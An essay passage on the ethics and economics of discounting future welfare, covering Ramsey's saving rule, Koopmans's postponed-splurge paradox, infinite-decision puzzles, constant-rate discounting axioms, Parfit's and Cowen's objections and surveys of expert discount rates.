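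Whether a planner can choose σ depends on what the planner is adding up. Ramsey added up enjoyment, and how quickly enjoyment rises with consumption is a fact about people, which a planner can't change to get a different saving rate. Asheim and Buchholz instead use the curvature of the utility function to express how much society minds inequality between generations, which a planner can choose. This still treats the generations equally, but it may no longer add up welfare in the sense Ramsey and Sidgwick meant.

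Another reply is that returns diminish as capital accumulates, which kept saving to about a third of output in Cai and Nitta's model. But Ramsey's rule doesn't include the return, so in his model diminishing returns can reduce saving out of a given income only by lowering bliss. Even if a country's output, after replacing worn-out capital, could never exceed twice today's level, under Ramsey's rule it should save about 63% now with logarithmic utility, and 41% if σ is 2. The share falls towards zero as the country approaches its ceiling, so the burden is temporary, but it falls on the poorest generations.

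Technical progress can make more difference, because it makes later people richer even if nobody saves more for them. Suppose that technology alone raises output by 2% a year, and that capital earns a third of output and wears out at 5% a year. In the long run consumption also grows by 2% a year. With Stern's values, people accumulate capital until its return falls to 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%. At that point capital is worth about 4.7 years of output. Each year people have to reinvest 7% of the value of that capital, 5% to replace what wears out and 2% to keep up with growth, which comes to 33% of output, compared with 98% in the simple economy.

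A country that starts with less capital would have to save more than 33% for a while. Asheim and Buchholz cite James Mirrlees and Sukhamoy Chakravarty, who used plausible models of whole economies and calculated that the present generation would have to save around half of national output. Mirrlees's work allowed for technical progress.

Dasgupta deliberately leaves free technical progress out of his model, and the economist Brad DeLong criticized him for it. Dasgupta responds that knowledge is one of the forms of capital in the model, so any growth that comes from it requires investment. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the return stays at 4% or 5% however much people invest, and the most extreme saving rates depend on that assumption. Stern also complained that the model was very artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but replied that with a large computer model, one can't tell which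 parameter is responsible for the results.

Whether Arrow's first premise is true therefore depends on the economy and the utility function. It is true if σ is 1.5 or less and capital stays productive as it accumulates, and both assumptions are plausible.

### Could a sound rule require it anyway?

Arrow's other premise rests on an intuition that morality can't demand such high saving of any generation, or even of every generation. According to Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern's *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), he later gave a different reason, that people save much less than impartiality implies. This is weaker evidence, because people may save less than they should for their descendants, who have no say in the matter.

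We can also accept the intuition and keep the ranking. A utility function ranks outcomes, and it can rank a future in which the living save two-thirds of their income above the alternatives without implying that they have a duty to save that much. Many people think this way about charity. They accept that the world might be better if someone gave away most of their salary, but they don't think it is wrong to keep more of it. Arrow's answer to the burden also allows people to do less than full impartiality would require, although he builds this into the weight that each generation gives to its own welfare.

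This reply removes the conflict in principle, but a government still has to choose a saving rate. If it maximizes the sum of welfare, it will impose the sacrifice whether or not anyone has a duty to make it. To avoid this, it would need a separate limit on what it may ask of people.

Saving for later generations also differs from most charity because the givers are poorer than the recipients. With Cline's values, consumption is about 14 times higher after 80 years than at the start. Asheim and Buchholz quote the philosopher John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism may demand heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for the sake of later, far richer ones. A utilitarian can answer that the sum already accounts for this, since an extra pound counts for less when a richer person gets it, and that the sacrifice is still worthwhile because each pound saved grows into so many. Anyone who remains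 unconvinced is objecting to how much weight the sum gives to the rich.

Koopmans wanted people to look at results like these before settling on a utility function. In the paper he gave at the Vatican study week, published in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he explained that the problem of optimal growth is too complicated, or at least too unfamiliar, for people to feel comfortable choosing a criterion in advance. Arrow quotes him as having an ethical preference for neutrality between generations, so he wasn't looking for an excuse to discount.

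In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans applied the method to an economy with diminishing returns. His verdict on discounting in this economy was "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin". If people discount, they stop accumulating earlier, and every distant generation consumes less than it might have. But avoiding this would mean consuming substantially less at the start.

Koopmans then described a case in which discounting looks worse. A population lives on a resource that it can neither replace nor fully recycle, and everyone dies when the resource runs out. Without discounting, the best plan gives the same ration to everyone who lives. With discounting, earlier people get larger rations and the resource runs out sooner, so some people who would have lived under the equal plan never do. He claimed only that the model showed why nobody can settle the discount rate in the abstract, not that it was realistic.

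His method is therefore more cautious than Arrow's argument. Arrow wanted a ranking to recommend acceptable choices for every physically possible set of opportunities. If impartial addition fails that test in the linear economy, a constant discount rate arguably fails it too when people depend on a dwindling resource.

### Whether discounting is the right remedy

Someone who accepts Arrow's argument could raise either δ or σ. Both reduce saving when people are getting richer, but Dasgupta points out that they have opposite effects when people are getting poorer. Suppose consumption is falling by 1% a year and σ is 2. With δ = 0, the consumption discount rate is −2%, so an extra pound counts for more if it goes to later, poorer people. With δ = 3%, the rate is +1%, so the pound counts for more if it goes to today's richer people. Raising δ is therefore an odd response if the objection is that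 the poor have to subsidize the rich.

Arrow's suggested rate of 1% might not lower the burden enough either. With σ at 1.5 and a 5% return, it reduces saving from 67% to 53%, which people who find 67% intolerable would probably still consider too high. Reducing saving to 30% would require a δ of 2.75%, at which welfare a century from now counts for about one-fifteenth as much as welfare today. Reaching 30% without discounting would require a σ of about 3.3.

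## Endless postponement, where every plan can be beaten by waiting longer

Ramsey assumed a constant population, and in his model a ceiling on utility could be enough for the community to have a best plan, but it is not enough in Koopmans's economy, where the population grows. If everyone's welfare counts equally there, people can always do more good by consuming their savings later, which Koopmans called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

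### Koopmans's postponed splurge

Koopmans's economy has diminishing returns, so each extra unit of capital per person adds less output than the one before. A growing population must also set aside part of its output every year to equip its new members. These two facts limit the consumption per person that the economy can sustain forever, and economists call the highest sustainable level the golden rule. At that level, extra capital earns a return equal to the rate of population growth.

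Suppose a million people live at the golden rule level and their number grows by 3% a year. This year each of them consumes £100 less, and they invest the £100 million at 3%. A century later the investment is worth about £1.9 billion and the population is about 19 million. If people spend the money then, each of those 19 million, who are otherwise just as well off as the first million, gets an extra £100. Nobody else's consumption changes.

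If people wait another century, 369 million people get the £100 for the same original sacrifice. Each year of delay adds 3% to the benefit. But every generation has the same reason to delay, and if they all act on it, nobody ever benefits from the sacrifice.

Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, proves Koopmans's result by extending the planning horizon. For any finite end date there is a best plan, which uses up all the capital by that date. As the date moves later, consumption at the start falls towards zero, and in the limit people save everything. Capital per person then grows until all output is needed to equip newcomers, and nobody ever consumes anything. The best plans therefore converge, as the horizon grows, to a plan that is as bad as any plan could be.

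Koopmans could avoid the paradox by counting each generation's average welfare once, however many people it contains. A best plan then exists without discounting, and it leads to the golden rule. In the example, a gain of £100 each for 19 million people would count for no more than a loss of £100 each for one million, so the splurge would achieve nothing. But this gives each later person about a nineteenth of the weight of each earlier person, which amounts to discounting individuals at 3% a year.

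In his paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans concluded that there seems to be no way to weight everyone equally in a population that grows forever. He thought this suggested that an endless future places "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He attributed the problem to population growth, not just to the infinite number of people, because Ramsey had found a fair solution for an endless future with a constant population.

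No real population can grow at 3% forever. At that rate, 8 billion people would become about 55,000 billion billion in a thousand years. The returns may not last either. Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, asks whether we would be much better off today if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. He doubts that material investment pays off over such long periods, although cultural legacies and an unspoiled planet might. These are good reasons to think we don't face Koopmans's paradox in practice, but the underlying problem can arise without any growth.

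### Gale's cake

In the earlier cake example, which Dasgupta attributes to David Gale in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an endless line of people must share a cake that neither grows nor spoils. Everyone counts equally, and an extra bite does less for someone who already has more. If one person's slice is larger than another's, moving some cake from the larger slice to the smaller one is an improvement, so only an equal division could be best. But the only way to give infinitely many people equal slices of a finite cake is to give them all nothing, which is the worst division.

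Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their share of the cake. If people share it equally, their total utility is 10 for 100 people, 100 for 10,000 people, and 1,000 for a million people. Including more people always raises the total as long as their number is finite, but if infinitely many people will ever live and the cake is divided equally among all of them, the total is zero.

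### No best option, and sensible steps to the worst one

One person can face the same problem. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a case that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. The owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, must decide when to drink it.

The same structure appears with a button that gives t units of utility if someone presses it after t steps. Pressing it after 100 steps gives 100 units, waiting one more step gives 101, and never pressing it gives nothing. This can also happen when the payoff is bounded. If the button gives 1 − (1/2)ᵗ units, the payoff never reaches 1, but waiting another step always increases it.

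In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne cite Landesman's 1995 case of a charitable trust as a realistic example. Like the community's fund for eye operations, the trust does more good the longer it waits to spend its money.

These cases have two problems, and one can occur without the other. The first is that there is no best option. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, imagines a genie who will give you any level of well-being you name. Whatever level you choose, you could have chosen a higher one. But you choose only once, and you can easily end up with a wonderful life.

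The other problem is that a series of sensible steps can lead to the worst outcome. In a story by Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After that he will return to Purgatory forever. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. After 100 deals he has earned 200 days in Heaven, but every evening he has just as good a reason to take another deal, so he spends eternity in Hell and never reaches Heaven.

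*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes such cases as a discontinuity at infinity. The choices in an infinite sequence approach a limit choice that is much worse than their utilities would suggest. With the button that gives 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, the value approaches 1 as the wait gets longer, but waiting forever gives 0. The paper also argues that people in these situations can be exploited through a series of trades, like people with circular preferences, even though their preferences have no obvious flaw.

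The distinction between the two problems helps in assessing Rendall's defence of adding up welfare without discounting. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, argues that this view could never trap us in endless saving. One reason he gives in the demandingness paper is that a moral rule must apply to every generation in a similar position. If we ought to save nearly everything, so should everyone after us, and people would be poor forever, which no plausible theory could require.

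Rendall is right that someone who cares about total welfare has no reason to want endless saving, which is about the worst outcome by that standard. But it follows only that somebody should stop saving, not when. Rendall accepts that we can't use this view to work out how much to save without knowing when the world will end. He thinks discounting is a defensible response if people combine it with a rule against risking catastrophe.

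### When each agent relies on the next

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses a puzzle that looks similar but has a different source. It comes from research on how an AI system could trust successors that reason as it does. Each agent in an endless line gets one chance to press a button. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 if nobody does. Waiting doesn't make the button more valuable, so the first agent can get the best possible result by pressing immediately.

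Yet the first agent may not press the button. Suppose it trusts the second agent to press the button unless the second has proved that a later agent will. The first agent then concludes that some later agent will press it, giving the first agent utility 1 without doing anything. The second agent reasons in the same way about the third, and so on, so no agent ever presses the button.

Each step seems reasonable, but the argument has no base case, meaning a starting point that doesn't depend on another such step. The first agent's confidence depends on what the second will do, the second's on what the third will do, and so on. A last agent would have nobody to rely on and would press, so all the earlier agents would be right to rely on it, but an endless line has no last agent. Every agent can be certain that a later one will press, and none will ever see proof that this is false, because there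 are always more agents to come.

Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the fault precise. If every theory in an infinite series includes the standard axioms of arithmetic and proves the next theory sound (roughly, that whatever the next one proves is true), then the theories can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They fit only "nonstandard" number systems, which also contain numbers larger than every ordinary one. In the button case, a theory may prove that somebody presses the button at some step, but that step could be one of these extra numbers, and so come after every step that will ever happen.

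A deadline solves this problem. If the first agent can arrange for the thousandth agent to press the button whatever happens, every agent before it can safely wait. The choice of the thousandth agent is arbitrary but harmless, because the button is worth the same at every step. If the button instead gives t units after t steps, a later deadline would always give more.

### Stopping when the result is good enough

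Tucker reports that many philosophers, including Pollock, Michael Slote and David Schmidtz, think it is rational to choose some arbitrarily high level of well-being from the genie. Roy Sorensen disagrees, holding that when there is no best option, any choice is irrational. But even if he is right, the same criticism applies to drinking the wine after ten years, after fifty or never, so it gives the owner no reason to leave the bottle in the cellar.

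Someone facing the genie may want as much well-being as possible and settle for a particular amount only because there is no highest one. This isn't "satisficing" in Tucker's sense, which applies only to people who aim for a good enough result and don't care about getting more. So we can accept stopping in these cases without concluding that people should generally be content with less than the best.

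The objection is that the utility function doesn't specify how much is enough. If the community decides that 1,000 eye operations are enough, it spends its £100,000 fund in year 48. If it decides on 10,000, it waits until year 95. Its choice of threshold determines when it spends the money, just as an arbitrary end date would. A threshold would be easier to defend if it were based on a fact, such as the number of people who need the operation, but in this example there are always more patients.

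The person with the button could instead leave the date to chance. Suppose they toss a coin after 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, and press the first time it lands heads. They have a one in two chance of getting 2 units, a one in four chance of 4, a one in eight chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, and they are virtually certain to press eventually. But they have a seven in eight chance of getting 8 units or less, and they would do better by tossing the coin one step later each time.

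### Committing to a date in advance

Arntzenius and colleagues see nothing wrong with Trump's individual decisions. They would rather not restrict decision theory to finite cases, because doing so seems ad hoc. They also reject the idea that each decision is rational but the whole sequence is not. People make decisions one at a time, so a rule about sequences would give them no motive to act differently on any particular evening.

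Instead, they argue that Trump gets into trouble because he cannot bind himself. If he could sign up in advance for exactly 1,000 deals, he would spend 1,000 days in Hell and then 2,000 in Heaven. A perfectly rational person can therefore avoid disaster by making all the decisions at once instead of one by one.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) reads the defence as relying on the general claim that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when people can't bind themselves, that doesn't count against the rule. He argues that this claim has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't help someone who can't bind themselves and has to decide what to do this evening. Binding also doesn't settle how many deals Trump should sign up for, since 1,001 would be better than 1,000.

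Binding is harder when the decisions belong to different generations. Franklin managed it through his will, and although his dates were arbitrary, they ensured that the cities eventually spent the money. A whole society has no executor to enforce its plans. If people today save for a splurge in 2200, anyone alive before 2200 can spend the money early, and the people alive in 2200 can decide to save it for 2300 instead.

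### Allowing for failure

People might also stop waiting because something could go wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Yudkowsky's line of agents ends before the next one can act. The first agent should then press, because pressing gives it utility 1 for certain, while relying on the others gives it at most 0.99 on average.

This works only if there is some chance that all the later agents fail. It isn't enough for each of them to have some chance of failing. Suppose the line is certain to continue forever and each agent independently has only a 1% chance of pressing. The probability that somebody eventually presses is then 1, so the first agent again has nothing to gain by pressing.

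Risk can also create a best time to press when the payoff grows. If the button giving t units has a 1% chance of permanently failing at each step, the expected payoff from planning to press after t steps is t × 0.99ᵗ. This is highest at 99 and 100 steps, where it is about 36.6 units. The person has a good reason to press the button then, based on facts about the button rather than a preference for having things early.

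The objection is that the payoff may grow fast enough to outweigh the risk of waiting, as the eye operation fund did despite the risk of extinction. Even a very high risk may not prevent this. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and can keep tossing a coin. Heads triples the winnings, and tails ends the game with nothing. Each toss raises the expected winnings by half. Planning to stop after ten tosses has an expected value of about 58 units, but only one chance in 1,024 of winning anything. Someone who always takes another toss is virtually certain to end up with nothing.

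### Making very late events matter little

Another way to guarantee a best date is to require the kind of continuity that Maćkowiak assumed, under which plans that agree for long enough get nearly the same score. A plan to press the button after a million steps and a plan never to press it agree for the first million steps. So as the date of pressing moves later, the plan's score must approach the score for never pressing.

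This guarantees that some date is best. Suppose never pressing scores 0 and pressing after ten steps scores 5. Since the scores for later dates approach 0, they all stay below 5 after some point. Only finitely many dates can then do as well as step ten, and one of them must have the highest score. A ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee a best date. With the button that gives 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, the scores never exceed 1, but they keep rising toward 1 instead of approaching 0, so waiting longer is always better.

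A continuous utility function can prevent endless postponement, but it also makes anything far enough in the future hardly matter. Under such a function, there must be some finite length of time for which a civilization that flourishes and then dies out is almost as good as one that flourishes just as much forever. Many people would deny that any finite time is long enough. An impartial planner would also object that 1,000 eye operations do as much good in the distant future as they do today. Chichilnisky's rule adds separate weight for the very long run, but it gives up this kind of continuity, so postponement can return.

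### Forbidding consumption to fall

Shiell's proposal for Koopmans's economy keeps everyone's weight equal but allows only plans in which consumption per person never falls. This removes any reason to save for a splurge, because a splurge uses up capital and consumption has to fall afterwards. If a country starts with less capital than the golden rule requires, its best permitted plan is to build up to that level and stay there. This plan is best by the overtaking criterion, which ranks one plan above another if its running total of welfare moves ahead of the other's at some date and stays ahead.

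Without the restriction, overtaking gives no such answer. Shiell considers plans in which people build up more capital than the golden rule requires, splurge, and then settle at the golden rule level. For any such plan, another in which they splurge slightly later overtakes it.

Shiell recognizes that a separate ban looks ad hoc, because if falling consumption is bad, the utility function itself should reflect this. Shiell therefore proposes adding up how far each person's utility is from the golden rule level, above or below, and ranking plans with smaller totals higher. This resembles Ramsey's distance from bliss, except that having too much also counts as bad. Shiell defends the proposal as a contract between generations. Early generations agree to save so that later ones can reach the golden rule level, and later generations agree not to take more than that, since that would leave less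 for the people after them.

But this score can favour a plan that is worse for everyone. Suppose the golden rule level is 10 units of consumption. In one plan, generations alternately get 9 and 11 units. In another, they waste some of what they produce and alternately get 8.9 and 10. Every generation is worse off in the wasteful plan, but Shiell's score ranks it higher, because half the generations are exactly at the golden rule level and the others are only 0.1 units further from it than in the first plan. The score therefore violates even the weak Pareto principle. Shiell accepts this result as part of the contract, but anyone who cares about people's welfare has a strong reason to reject it.

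Shiell is more troubled that the score depends on technology. An invention that raises the golden rule level also changes the score for a given amount of consumption, even if the invention makes no difference to the people consuming it. Shiell suggests that a rational planner might adjust ethical principles to new technologies, but leaves the question open.

The restriction also depends on there being a highest level of consumption that people can sustain. If anyone eats a slice of Gale's cake, the people after them cannot all have at least as much, so the only permitted plan is for nobody to eat anything.

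The restriction doesn't help the community with the eye operations either. It rules out spending the whole fund at once, because there would be no operations the next year. The community could spend only the interest, which pays for five operations a year forever. But if it reinvests the first year's interest, it can pay for 5.25 operations every year after that. Consumption never falls under either plan, and from year 22 on, the second plan has paid for more operations in total. The community can make the same comparison a year later, and waiting will again be better.

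## Discounting at a constant rate, and what it does to the distant future

The usual way to stop endless postponement is to discount welfare at a constant rate. At a yearly rate of δ, the score of a utility stream is

V = u₀ + u₁/(1 + δ) + u₂/(1 + δ)² + u₃/(1 + δ)³ + …

Each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, so even infinitely many weights have a finite sum, (1 + δ)/δ. This sum is 101 at a discount rate of 1% a year and about 34 at 3%. If welfare has a ceiling, an endless future at that ceiling scores only 101 or about 34 times as much as its first year.

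Discounting at a constant rate gives a best option in several cases that had none. Suppose each step takes a year and the rate is 1%. For the button that gives t units after t steps, steps 100 and 101 tie as the best time to press. For the button that gives 1 − (1/2)ᵗ units, the best time is step 6. Gale's cake also has a best division if one person arrives each year. With square-root utility, the first person gets about 2% of the cake, and each later person gets about 2% less than the one before.

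The rate has to be high enough to keep the sum finite, though, because welfare may grow faster than the weights shrink. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives the condition for an economy in which consumption can grow by a factor α each year and utility is consumption to the power s. The sum is finite only if αˢ is less than 1 + δ. With 5% growth and square-root utility, welfare grows by about 2.5% a year, so δ must be higher than that. This is the same threshold as for the household with σ = 0.5.

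A discount rate can also be too high. Ramsey showed that if a community discounts welfare at more than the interest rate, its consumption falls towards the barest subsistence as it uses up its capital and borrows as much as it can.

The household earning 5% therefore needs a discount rate between the earlier threshold of (1 − σ) × 5% and 5% itself. For the eye operations, where σ = 0, both limits are 5%, so no constant discount rate makes the community spread its operations over time.

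### Koopmans's axioms

The formula might look like one arbitrary choice among many. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that some impatience follows from simple conditions on how to rank endless streams, at least for broad classes of streams. Bleichrodt and colleagues restate the main conditions more cleanly. In words, they are:

- **Continuity:** very small changes to a stream never cause a jump in how good it is.
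- **Sensitivity:** what happens in the first period can make a difference.
- **Separability:** how people trade off this period against the next doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.
- **Stationarity:** if two streams start with the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which is better.

Separability and stationarity do most of the work. Separability covers only the first two periods, but stationarity extends it to every later pair. A planner can then score each period separately and add up the results:

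V = v₀(x₀) + v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …

Here xₜ is what people consume in period t, and each period could still have its own scoring function, vₜ. If two streams have the same first period, stationarity means that removing it and moving the rest forward can't change their ranking. So scoring the remaining periods with v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on must give the same ranking as scoring them with v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on. This requires each function to be the same multiple, ρ, of the one before it, apart from added constants that don't affect the ranking. The weights are therefore 1, ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, which is discounting at a constant rate.

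So far ρ could be 1, which would mean no discounting, but continuity rules this out. Suppose one stream gives 6 units this year and 5 in every later year. Without discounting, it is better than 5 units every year but worse than 5.001, because the extra thousandth of a unit eventually adds up to more than the first year's extra unit. The same is true of any permanent gain, however small, so the stream jumps from better to worse as soon as the constant level rises above 5. At a 1% discount rate there is no jump, and the stream is as good as about 5.01 units every year.

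Impatience therefore follows from requiring that a small enough permanent gain can be worth less than a gain lasting one year. This is a substantial ethical claim, although it looks technical. Someone who cares equally about every generation could reasonably reject it.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also found a flaw in the original theorem. Koopmans applied his axioms to every conceivable stream, which unexpectedly forces utility to have an upper bound. They fix this by ranking only streams with a finite discounted sum, which they identify partly through a condition called "tail robustness". Under this condition, if a stream is better than receiving some constant level forever, it must still be better when that level replaces everything after a late enough date. This guarantees that such comparisons stop changing once the planning horizon is far enough away, but it does so by assuming that what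 happens very late hardly matters.

### Does reason require a constant rate?

Ramsey had already given a reason to keep the rate constant if people discount at all. Suppose people in 1928 used a higher rate for the next fifty years than for later years. They would compare enjoyment in 2000 with enjoyment in 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000, following the same rule, would use the higher rate. A constant rate avoids this conflict between generations.

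In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proved that only a constant rate leads people to keep their earlier plans when they reconsider them. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender, 2023) describes how this result made constant discounting a standard of rationality, although neither Ramsey nor Paul Samuelson, who developed the model, had presented it as one.

Callender thinks the standard argument has a gap. Many people choose $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away. This violates stationarity, but they hold both preferences at the same time, so they haven't changed their minds. If they still want to wait when the year is up, nobody can exploit them. Stationarity implies time consistency only if preferences are also time invariant, meaning that they depend on how far away the payments are and not on the calendar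 date. Any two of these three properties imply the third, but experiments have found that a substantial number of people violate time invariance.

Stationarity isn't obviously compelling in its own right, either. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a longer version of Callender's argument, gives the example of someone who never wants fish twice in a row. This person might prefer the menu fish-vegetables-fish to vegetables-fish-vegetables, but reverse that preference if both menus follow a fish dinner. They may enjoy the second fish dinner just as much but care about the pattern, which doesn't seem irrational. The same could be true of a society that cares whether its fortunes are improving or declining.

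Callender nevertheless offers a new argument for stationarity. If it doesn't matter whether an event is past, present or future, people's preferences shouldn't change merely because time passes, a property called time consistency. If the calendar date doesn't matter in itself, their preferences should also satisfy time invariance. Together these two properties imply stationarity. Callender acknowledges that both premises can be challenged, because people's tastes change, and anniversaries and wars can make particular dates important.

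Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, defends constant discounting by distinguishing the value of getting $100 a week from now from the value of getting it on 8 November. On 1 November the two values are the same. On 2 November the value of getting $100 on 8 November is higher, because the payment is closer, while the value of getting $100 a week from now hasn't changed. Someone who has lost track of the date must work out the value of the 8 November payment by averaging over how far away it might be. Spohn derives a constant discount rate from this relationship and one further assumption.

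These arguments are for a constant discount rate, but they don't show that the rate should be positive, since, as Callender points out, zero is also a constant rate. Neutrality about time doesn't seem to support counting welfare in 2100 for less than welfare in 2050, and Callender notes that a stricter version of neutrality requires a rate of zero.

### How quickly the future disappears

Small differences in a constant discount rate have enormous effects over long periods. Ramsey's example was a rate of about ¾% a year, which roughly halves the weight on welfare every hundred years. The table compares this rate with three others.

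| Yearly rate | Weight in 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| About ¾% (halving each century) | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000000000001 |

Even added together, the later years count for little. Suppose welfare would otherwise be the same every year forever, but a disaster will end it 500 years from now. At a 1% discount rate, losing everything after that date counts about as much as losing eight months of this year's welfare. At 3%, it counts about as much as losing seven minutes of this year's welfare.

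A constant rate also affects comparisons between two distant dates. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, calculates that at 5%, one death 200 years from now counts as much as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now. People alive today won't be alive at either date, so their impatience can hardly explain why the earlier death should count so much more.

Lowering the discount rate delays the problem but doesn't remove it. At any positive constant rate, there is a date after which a million lives count for less than one life today. That date is about 1,400 years away at 1% a year and nearly 14,000 years away at 0.1%.

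### Parfit and Cowen against discounting for time

Parfit's *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* argues that people who discount for time are using it as a stand-in for something else. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A mere difference in timing is morally neutral.
2. So if a later effect matters less, it must be because of some other fact, such as its being less likely or affecting richer people.
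3. These facts are only roughly correlated with time, and don't change by a fixed percentage every year.
4. So we should take account of these facts directly instead of discounting for time.

Much of the work shows that a discount rate gives wrong answers when it stands in for other considerations. For example, one argument for discounting is that people can reinvest an early benefit and so gain more from it. That argument doesn't apply to the loss of beautiful countryside to a new airport. Nobody can reinvest next year's enjoyment of the view, so the possibility of reinvestment is no reason to count later years of enjoyment for less.

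Parfit makes a similar point about a policy that might cause genetic deformities. If the government will compensate the victims, a case in twenty years is cheaper to provide for than a case next year, because the money can grow in the meantime. But the later deformity is just as bad. If the government won't pay compensation, the lower cost is irrelevant, though a planner who has built it into a discount rate may overlook this.

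The same reasoning applies to Arrow's worry about excessive sacrifice. Parfit imagines that the same sacrifice could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. With a discount rate, we may choose to prevent the minor one, even though preventing the major one would require no more of us. If the objection is that people alive today can't be required to sacrifice too much, a planner should limit their sacrifice without discounting the value of later lives.

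Parfit adds that distance in space also correlates with things that matter. Our families usually live closer to us than strangers do, but nobody suggests that we should care some percentage less about the effects of our actions for each yard of distance.

Cowen starts from the idea that costs and benefits are equally real whenever they arrive. In earlier work with Parfit, he imagined someone learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 400 million lives today, and at a high enough rate even the dessert could outweigh a life.

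People's desire to have good things sooner gives us no reason to count later people's welfare for less. Cowen leaves open whether it is rational to be impatient for good things in one's own life. But impatience, if it is a reason at all, is a reason only for someone who has to wait, and people who haven't been born aren't waiting. He adds that medieval peasants didn't benefit from being born before us.

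His strangest example is a spacecraft that travels close to the speed of light and returns millions of years from now with its crew hardly any older. If we discount by the date on Earth, it's not worth giving them enough fuel to land safely. We could discount by the crew's own clocks instead, but then it's hard to explain why these people matter and others living on Earth at the same date don't.

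Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that some members of "future generations" are already alive. At a 3% annual discount rate, the welfare at age 80 of a girl born today counts about 9% as much as that of an 80-year-old now. According to *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, the discount rate within lives must equal the rate between generations to avoid strongly counterintuitive results, and both could plausibly be zero.

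The weakest point in Parfit's argument is its first premise, because someone can deny it. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, examines a related argument about people's preferences over their own pleasures and pains. That argument holds that rational preferences ignore arbitrary differences, and that the date of an experience is one. But on a view associated with David Hume, basic preferences don't need reasons, so a basic preference isn't irrational for lacking one. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments on both sides.

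Hume's view may excuse someone who would rather have their own pain later, but it does less to excuse a government choosing which people to harm. Those people can reasonably ask for a justification, and the fact that they were born later is a weak one. Mogensen argues that partiality towards nearer generations might provide a better one.

### The appeal to people's actual preferences

Another defence of discounting is that governments should respect what their citizens want. If most people care less about the distant future, a government that ignores their preferences may seem paternalistic or authoritarian. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, reports that theoretically inclined economists were emphasising this argument more.

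Parfit replies that this argument confuses two questions: whether a community is justified in caring less about later effects, and whether its government should overrule a community that does. Democracy is relevant to the second question, but a majority vote can't show that later people's welfare is less important.

This reply seems right, though in practice an elected government may have no legitimate way to impose a zero rate on unwilling voters. But the voters still need to decide how to vote, and consulting their own preferences to find out whether those preferences are justified would be circular.

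The appeal to preferences also leaves out most of the people affected. Cowen points out that later generations can't bid in today's markets, so interest rates don't reflect what they would pay for better treatment. He admits their bids are hard to estimate, because converting their wealth into today's money already requires a discount rate.

In his paper, Ramsey imagined families that last forever, each discounting at a different constant rate. In the long run, families with rates below the interest rate reach bliss, and the rest live at the subsistence level. Ramsey called these two classes the thrifty and the improvident, but most of the improvident would be poor because of their ancestors' impatience rather than their own.

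### What experts recommend

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They approached 627 people and used 197 replies, of which 180 gave a rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. About 38% of those who answered chose 0.1% or less. Economists are more willing than philosophers to discount welfare, but many of these specialists agree with Ramsey.

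The economists agreed more about the overall discount rate for public projects, which also reflects growing wealth. The median was 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. This agreement doesn't settle the ethical question, because someone with no pure time preference can reach 2% by expecting consumption to grow at 2% a year and setting σ to 1.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they identified with relevant publications, 29 replied, but only 14 gave a rate of pure time preference, with a median of 0.075%. The philosophers' median σ was 1.25, higher than the economists' 1. In a standard climate model these differences nearly cancel, and both sets of medians lead to policies that limit warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

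They don't cancel when the question is how much the distant future matters. Welfare 500 years from now is weighted at 69% using the philosophers' median rate, 8% using the economists' median and 0.4% using the economists' mean. Fourteen philosophers are too few for a precise estimate, especially as many of the others declined to reduce the question to a number. Some answers may also not measure pure time preference. One economist suggested a rate of about 0.2% to reflect the risk of catastrophe, and one philosopher also thought it reasonable to include existential risk.

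### Discounting for extinction

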